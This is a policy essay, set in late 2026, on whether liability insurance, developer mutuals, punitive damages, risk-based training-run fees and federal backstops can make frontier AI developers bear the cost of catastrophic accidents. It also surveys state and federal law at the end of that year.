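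Liability might not delay a release even when a developer expects to pay for all the harm. As a rough example, if Anthropic had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of owing $20 billion for an accident, halving that chance would be worth $10 million a year. If a new model added 10% to its revenue, that would be about $18 million a day at the third-quarter rate. A safety test that halved the risk but delayed the release by a day would therefore cost more in lost sales than it saved in a year.

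If the chance of the accident were 1 in 100, halving it would be worth $100 million a year, enough to justify a delay of about five days. The justified delay is somewhat longer because lost sales overstate lost profits, but a developer that fears losing customers to a rival for good would accept a shorter one. The length depends mainly on how likely the company thinks the accident is. An insurer's refusal could make a difference if it convinced managers that they had underestimated the odds, but a refusal without an estimate of those odds is unlikely to do that.

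### Will uninsured customers buy less AI?

CSIS argues that insurers' withdrawal will matter a great deal, through its effect on the businesses that deploy AI rather than on developers directly. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. As policies renew, businesses may find that AI isn't covered, or even that using it could void the cover they already have. Developers' contracts leave these businesses with most of the loss, and their own customers may refuse to deal with an uninsured supplier. The businesses might then use less AI, which would cut developers' revenue.

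CSIS says that in the worst case this could bring the AI revolution to "a screeching halt". It wants faster adoption and treats the slowdown as a problem for the government to fix, but people who want to restrain developers could welcome it.

The argument is strong because lost sales would hurt developers quickly. If exclusions led customers to cut their spending with Anthropic by 10%, Anthropic would lose about $6.7 billion in sales a year at the third-quarter rate. That is more than 20 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover, and Anthropic would lose it even if no accident happened.

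Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled while insurers were adopting the standard exclusions, which took effect in January. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second. First-half revenue was $16.3 billion, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter.

Anthropic's growth did slow, from roughly 147% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and the amount it added fell from about $6.9 billion to $5.2 billion. Mowshowitz blames a period of weaker model quality compared with OpenAI's, along with customers' concerns about how Anthropic retains their data. These explain the slowdown better than exclusions do, and customers who leave for a rival developer are still using AI.

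Cost is another explanation. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes "sticker shock" among companies. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

These figures count against a large effect so far, but they are a weak test of CSIS's prediction, because CSIS says that most existing policies still cover AI and expects trouble at the next round of renewals. Developers also get a disproportionate share of their revenue from big companies, which can bear their own losses, so a building contractor who stopped using AI because of an exclusion would barely affect Anthropic's revenue. A better test, which nobody seems to have done, would compare businesses whose policies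 renewed with an exclusion in early 2026 to similar businesses that kept their old wording until the end of the year.

If customers did start to hold back, developers would probably respond much as they did over copyright. In 2023, when businesses worried that AI output would infringe copyrights, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to defend them. A developer could similarly promise to pay when its model gives a customer's client false information. That promise would make the developer more careful about false information, but not necessarily about engineered diseases, which few customers would mention in a negotiation.

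Promising to cover every customer's loss from a fault in its model would be much more dangerous for a developer. In the example of the 10,000 businesses, the promise would cost $50 billion, well over a third of Anthropic's present funds. The developer would take on the correlated loss that insurers are trying to avoid. It would also have far more reason to prevent the fault than under a contract that caps its liability at $1 billion.

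## Compulsory insurance and government backstops for AI

Frontier developers can operate without catastrophe cover because no law requires them to buy it. If a law did, refusal by insurers would shut a developer down, however much cash it had. With a free government backstop, refusal would cost the developer nothing, because taxpayers would provide the cover that private insurers withheld. Most proposals for AI fall between these extremes and try to make carelessness expensive without stopping development altogether.

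### Deep cover for a few developers

Trout compares two possible insurance laws. Under the weaker one, many developers and deployers would have to carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms, but insurers could choose their own exclusions. Insurers would probably compete to sell these policies, but they would exclude the worst disasters. Trout expects the richest companies, such as Google and Microsoft, to satisfy the law through captives (insurers they own themselves), so nobody outside those companies would have money at stake in their safety.

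Trout's preferred law would apply only to the few frontier developers, and only to specific catastrophes. Each developer would need at least roughly $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial strength rating. A captive insurer that covered only its owner would not count. The policy could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

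The best argument for this design is that it would make an insurer study the danger in advance. Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies and using the claims to work out what to charge. That approach is too risky for an insurer that could lose $2 billion on one customer. People in the industry told Trout that insurers already give a disproportionate share of their attention to policies above about $100 million.

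The developers could afford $2 billion of cover. It would cost $120 million to $200 million a year at 6% to 10% of the limit, the rate Trout expects for smaller catastrophe policies. Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026.

But $2 billion is only 4% of the smallest societal-scale loss, and Anthropic could pay it more than 60 times over from funds on hand. For a developer that rich, the benefit of the law would have to come from the insurer's inspections, since the insurance payout would add little to what the developer could already pay.

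The larger problem is that nobody may be willing to sell the policy. Trout expects private supply to fail at limits much above $500 million, so a $2 billion requirement could by itself stop frontier development. Trout calls that outcome "a pyrrhic victory" and wants lawmakers to prevent it by either encouraging developers to form a mutual or threatening to create a joint underwriting association, a pool through which regulators make insurers offer the cover together. The pool's higher premiums are meant to push developers towards the mutual.

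Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is less worried about stopping a developer. He argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that if a company has to slow down because it can't afford the premium for its practices, "that is the system working". This is persuasive if the premium is high because the company is careless, but much less so if insurers lack the capital, because their refusal would then stop careful and careless developers alike.

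### A mutual owned by the developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist proposed that developers insure one another. Their mutual would enforce safety standards, pay for shared safety research and have members review each other's accidents. They argue that lawsuits are a poor way to learn from accidents, because most end in a settlement drafted by lawyers without any expert finding out what went wrong. All three work for the AI insurer AIUC, which could gain from such a scheme.

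Trout finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, give the example of the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. It encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment. An article for the Institute for Law & AI points out that an insurer covering a whole street gains more from a fireproof house than the owner does, because the house also protects the ones next door.

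Suppose five developers form a mutual that covers each of them for $2 billion and divides every loss equally. If one causes a $2 billion accident, it pays only $400 million, so it has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. The other four pay the remaining $1.6 billion, so they have a strong reason to inspect it. Unlike an ordinary insurer, they also employ people who know how to train a frontier model. Trout suggests developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators have done with their industry's safety body.

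The mutual works badly if all five members have the same weakness. If one method of attack causes a $2 billion loss at each company, the mutual owes $10 billion and each member pays $2 billion, the same as it would have paid alone. The mutual would need outside reinsurance to spread that loss, and reinsurers are already wary of covering it.

Developers might also have little interest in joining a mutual, since they would be agreeing to pay for their rivals' mistakes. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a rule, shared residual liability, that could change this. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible developer could pay, the other frontier developers would have to contribute to the rest, much as reactor owners do after a nuclear accident. If a developer with $10 billion caused $50 billion of harm, its competitors would have to cover the other $40 billion. Developers would therefore have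 a reason to monitor each other even without a mutual, and probably a reason to form one. Many of the largest American law firms already insure each other through mutuals, although they compete for clients.

A mutual of rival developers could also become a cartel. If the law required insurance and the mutual was the only seller, its members could keep a new competitor out by refusing to cover it. They might also use safety meetings to agree on prices or release dates. Lawmakers could make exclusion less likely by requiring the mutual to accept any developer that met published standards. Collusion is harder to prevent, because members would need to discuss their plans in some detail to judge the risk they were insuring.

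Trout warns that a single insurer for the whole industry could reduce its claims by keeping safety standards low, because under a negligence rule courts often judge a company by comparing it with the rest of its industry. Strict liability would remove that incentive.

### Making near misses expensive

Compulsory insurance works only if the policyholder is likely to be held liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told California's advisers that without liability, insurance probably wouldn't make AI companies bear their costs. If the courts decide that a developer owes nothing for a criminal's misuse of its model, a $2 billion policy against such misuse gives neither the developer nor its insurer much reason to prevent it.

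Liability has its own limit, because it is too late to sue if AI destroys the world. The host of AXRP raised this problem with Weil in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Weil's answer is to make developers pay earlier, in cases where AI causes harm short of catastrophe. A court would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's own loss, to reflect the catastrophe the developer had risked.

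The size of the award follows from the odds:

Punitive damages = expected cost of the catastrophe ÷ chance of a near miss that reaches court

Suppose a developer's weak security creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe whose victims would collect almost nothing. The expected cost is $100 million a year. Suppose the same weakness also has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a small accident that leads to a lawsuit. The court would have to award $10 billion in that lawsuit for the developer to bear the full $100 million a year on average.

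Few developers could pay such an award, so Weil would also require them to carry insurance. The plan's strongest feature is that developers pay while there is still time to improve. It also gives them a reason to fix a weakness before anyone is seriously hurt, even if the government has not foreseen that weakness.

The practical problems are severe. If the small accident did $10 million of damage, the punitive award would be 1,000 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. California and New York generally don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages, so insurers there would have no stake in avoiding them unless the law changed. Trout adds that some catastrophes may have no near misses, that juries would have to guess the odds, and that a developer might get better value from spending on good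 lawyers than on safety.

Weil accepts that private insurance can't cover the largest losses, because an insurer could no more pay a $16 trillion claim than its customer could. The premium would therefore reflect little of the risk of such a disaster. Weil proposes requiring insurers to publish their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones and keeping some direct government oversight.

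Weil also argues that the same precautions prevent both large and small accidents. The July breach at Hugging Face involved weakened safeguards and a failure to contain a model, which could also lead to something far worse. The argument is probably right for escapes and thefts. It is less convincing for engineered diseases, since a developer could contain its model well and still sell a version that gave a customer dangerous advice.

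### A government fee for each training run

In 2024, before joining AIUC, Trout proposed that the government, rather than private insurers, promise to pay for AI catastrophes. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee for this coverage. Model size would be measured by effective compute, the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

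The scheme would set the fee in four steps:

1. A government agency lists possible disasters and estimates the damage from each.
2. Experts, including the developers' own, estimate how likely a training run of a given size is to cause each disaster within a set period.
3. The agency multiplies each probability by the damage and adds up the results.
4. The developer pays that amount before it starts the run.

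The table shows an imaginary run with two possible disasters. It uses $16 trillion for the disease, which is Weil's figure for what Covid cost the United States. The last column shows what a developer with $100 billion in assets would expect to lose without the scheme if it were liable for all the harm.

| Disaster | Damage | Experts' estimate | Fee | Developer's expected loss without the scheme |
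|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a power grid | $50 billion | 1 in 500 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Engineered disease | $16 trillion | 1 in 50,000 | $320 million | $2 million |
| Total | | | $420 million | $102 million |

The fee makes little difference to the developer's incentive to prevent the grid attack, because it could afford to pay for the damage anyway, but it matters much more for the disease. Without the scheme, halving the chance of an outbreak is worth $1 million to the developer. If the fee falls in line with the risk, halving the chance saves it $160 million.

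However, the fee has to reflect the developer's safeguards. Trout criticises the fees that nuclear operators paid for government cover because they depended only on a reactor's power, so an owner could not reduce them by running the plant more safely. A fee based only on effective compute would have the same fault. It would encourage developers to train smaller models, but two developers training models of the same size would pay the same fee even if one had much better safeguards. Experts would need to assess each developer separately, with enough access to judge its safeguards.

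Trout's way of getting honest estimates is a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how other experts will answer. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If experts expect 15% of their colleagues to choose "more than 1 in 10,000" and 30% do, those who chose it earn a bonus. In theory, an expert who believes that most others are answering honestly will do best by answering honestly too.

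A developer has a reason to give a low estimate if doing so would reduce its fee. Trout suggests calculating each developer's fee without using its own estimate, so that a low estimate would only help its competitors. Developers could still agree to give low estimates, so Trout also proposes fining them for collusion and rewarding whistleblowers.

The method rewards experts for honesty, but honest experts can still be wrong about something that has never happened. They may also disagree so much that the fee depends on how the agency combines their answers. If half of them put the chance of the disease at 1 in 5,000 and the other half at 1 in 500,000, the average is about 1 in 9,900. Using that average would make the disease part of the fee $1.6 billion, five times the figure in the table.

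The government might also set a low fee for political reasons. If the AI fee were as low as the one reactor owners paid under the original Price-Anderson Act, the scheme would protect developers from lawsuits while charging them almost nothing for the risk they create.

Trout would spend the money on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with several backers. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would raise the total to $16 million, but it would add nothing if one developer gave the whole $4 million. Developers would have a reason to support research that helped them all, because better safety could lower everyone's fees.

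### A federal backstop in layers

In a paper for CSIS, Gregory Allen proposes a federal backstop to keep AI insurable. Developers or their insurers would pay the first part of a catastrophic loss, the industry would pay the next part through charges after the accident, and the government would pay the rest. Allen takes the rough amounts, about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, from the July 2026 report by AIUC and others. The table assumes a pool of $20 billion.

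| Total loss | Private cover | Industry pool | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | $0 | $0 |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion | $0 |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $20 billion | $79.5 billion |

The argument for a government backstop is that insurers would know the most they could lose, which could bring them back into the market, and victims of a very large accident would have a reliable source of money. The industry would still pay the first $20.5 billion. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a similar structure, but with compulsory insurance for frontier developers and an industry pool for frequent, smaller losses.

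Allen models the plan on the Price-Anderson Act, but the federal government no longer indemnifies large reactors under that law. The plan would therefore be more generous to the AI industry than the act now is to the nuclear industry.

Such a backstop could easily make a rich developer less careful. Suppose five developers fund the $20 billion pool equally, and the law frees them from any further liability. A developer that caused $100 billion of harm would pay $4 billion from its own funds. Without the backstop, a developer with $131 billion might have to pay the full $100 billion. The backstop would cut its potential loss by 96%, far more than any private insurance policy could.

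Congress could avoid most of this by letting the government recover its payments from the developer responsible, or by charging a risk-based fee like Trout's. Allen's paper argues that industry money should pay out before the government's, but it doesn't settle how much of its own wealth a developer would still risk. CSIS reports that the AIUC group, which generally favours government involvement, found that the terrorism backstop works as a subsidy and may have encouraged carelessness.

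Allen would have Congress prepare the backstop now but put it into effect only once a national database of AI accidents had shown which losses insurers can't cover. The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe clearly and specify who certifies one, to avoid years of litigation like Merck's over NotPetya. Allen says that if private insurers manage by themselves, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. The government would spend nothing in that case, but the promise of a backstop could still affect how developers behave before any disaster.

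Catastrophe bonds would compensate victims with investors' money instead of taxpayers'. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue a minimum amount of these bonds before granting a licence. A separate company would hold the money until the bond ended or a disaster triggered payment, so victims wouldn't depend on the developer or an insurer staying solvent. This requirement would be a kind of insurance mandate, and it would fail if investors refused to buy the bonds, just as other mandates would fail if insurers refused to provide cover.

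### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

The most common objection to compulsory AI insurance is that nobody can price the risk. Weil replies that insurers can offer cover without knowing the true odds, as long as they can set a price they are willing to accept. They insured satellites before they had a record of failed launches. Insurers could base premiums on a developer's computing power, its test results and how widely it releases a model, and review the policy whenever it began a much larger training run or published a model's weights. Developers that were hard to assess would pay more, which would encourage them to let inspectors in.

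Trout concedes that insurers may struggle to tell careful developers from careless ones, but argues that even a crude price based on the size of the business would discourage developers from releasing models too quickly and too widely. Insurers could also require specific safeguards as a condition of cover, as they did with multi-factor authentication.

Those conditions would probably matter more than the price. A $2 billion policy against a 1-in-1,000 annual risk has an expected loss of $2 million a year, but at the 8% return assumed earlier, the charge for capital is $160 million. Unless the insurer also decided that it needed less capital, a developer that halved its risk would save only $1 million on a premium of $162 million, or about 0.6%.

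Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose preparing insurers for the task cheaply with an AI version of the Treasury's yearly exercise on hypothetical terrorist attacks. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part in the exercise since 2017. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. An AI scenario might involve a system that shut down hospitals or helped someone make a biological weapon.

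The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so an AI version would be worth the money if it revealed a single serious gap. Insurers would have to check how many customers relied on the same model and whether their policies would pay. These checks could expose silent cover long before a court had to rule on it. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the exercise to calm some exaggerated fears, because underwriters would have to put figures on them.

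*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind combining imagined disasters with underwriting. But the Treasury's exercise estimates the cost of an attack, not its likelihood. A similar exercise for AI would help insurers estimate the size of a loss, but they would have to find its probability elsewhere, perhaps from an expert survey like the one Trout proposes. The exercise would also miss any disaster the government failed to imagine.

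### Who should be able to say no

A mandate would let insurers decide which companies may develop frontier AI. CSIS acknowledges that this is uncomfortable, since nobody elects insurers and they have no duty to consider the public's interests. An insurer might refuse a developer whose model would save many lives, because the insurer would share in the losses but not the benefits.

Allen replies that relying on legislation has often been worse. Congress debated cybersecurity for decades while insurers were setting requirements, and laws can be out of date by the time they pass. Weil would also have the government set how much cover developers need and check that insurers can pay claims, while insurers would assess the technology.

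Neither reply would much help a developer that insurers refuse unfairly. A right of appeal to a regulator would help, but the regulator would then need the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. Trout's joint underwriting association removes the insurers' veto by making them offer cover. Because they could no longer threaten to refuse, which is their strongest threat, they would have to rely on high prices and safety conditions to influence a reckless customer.

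Many lawmakers prefer independent verification organisations, private auditors that a government licenses to check AI companies. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own auditors, as banks once chose the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds. An insurer, by contrast, would lose its own money if it approved a dangerous developer. Allen answers that the proposed laws would license the auditors and restrict their financial ties to developers, and that insurers could use the audits too. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes these organisations, paid for Allen's research.

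### The law in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI developers, but none appears to require them to buy liability insurance. The laws focus on safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois also requires outside audits.

Some state proposals would reduce developers' liability instead. According to CSIS, an Ohio bill would require courts to presume that a company isn't liable for a harm if a licensed auditor had verified its system against that kind of risk. California's SB 813 would have offered a similar liability shield, but Weil reports that it failed this session. Connecticut passed a milder version, in which an audit counts as evidence in court. If shields like Ohio's became common, developers would need less insurance, and their insurers would have less reason to care about accidents.

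The main bipartisan bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors but not to carry insurance. Weil says adding an insurance requirement would take only an amendment. An earlier draft would also have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, which might have prevented states from requiring insurance.

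The Trump administration publicly supports holding developers liable. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's AI task force told companies to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

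This policy relies on lawsuits instead of regulation, so waiving developers' liability would undercut it. But compulsory insurance would be the kind of new rule that Bessent and Sacks want to avoid. The administration's approach therefore leaves developers exposed to lawsuits without ensuring that they could pay for the damage from a disaster.

Anthropic has also supported liability in place of some advance regulation. In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, it asked lawmakers to focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. It wanted courts to consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether the company had been careless. That would give developers a reason to write good plans, but it would not help victims whose losses exceeded the developer's assets.

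Developers' liability under existing law is also unclear. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility. An insurer selling a compulsory policy today would have to guess both how far a developer is liable and how likely a disaster is.
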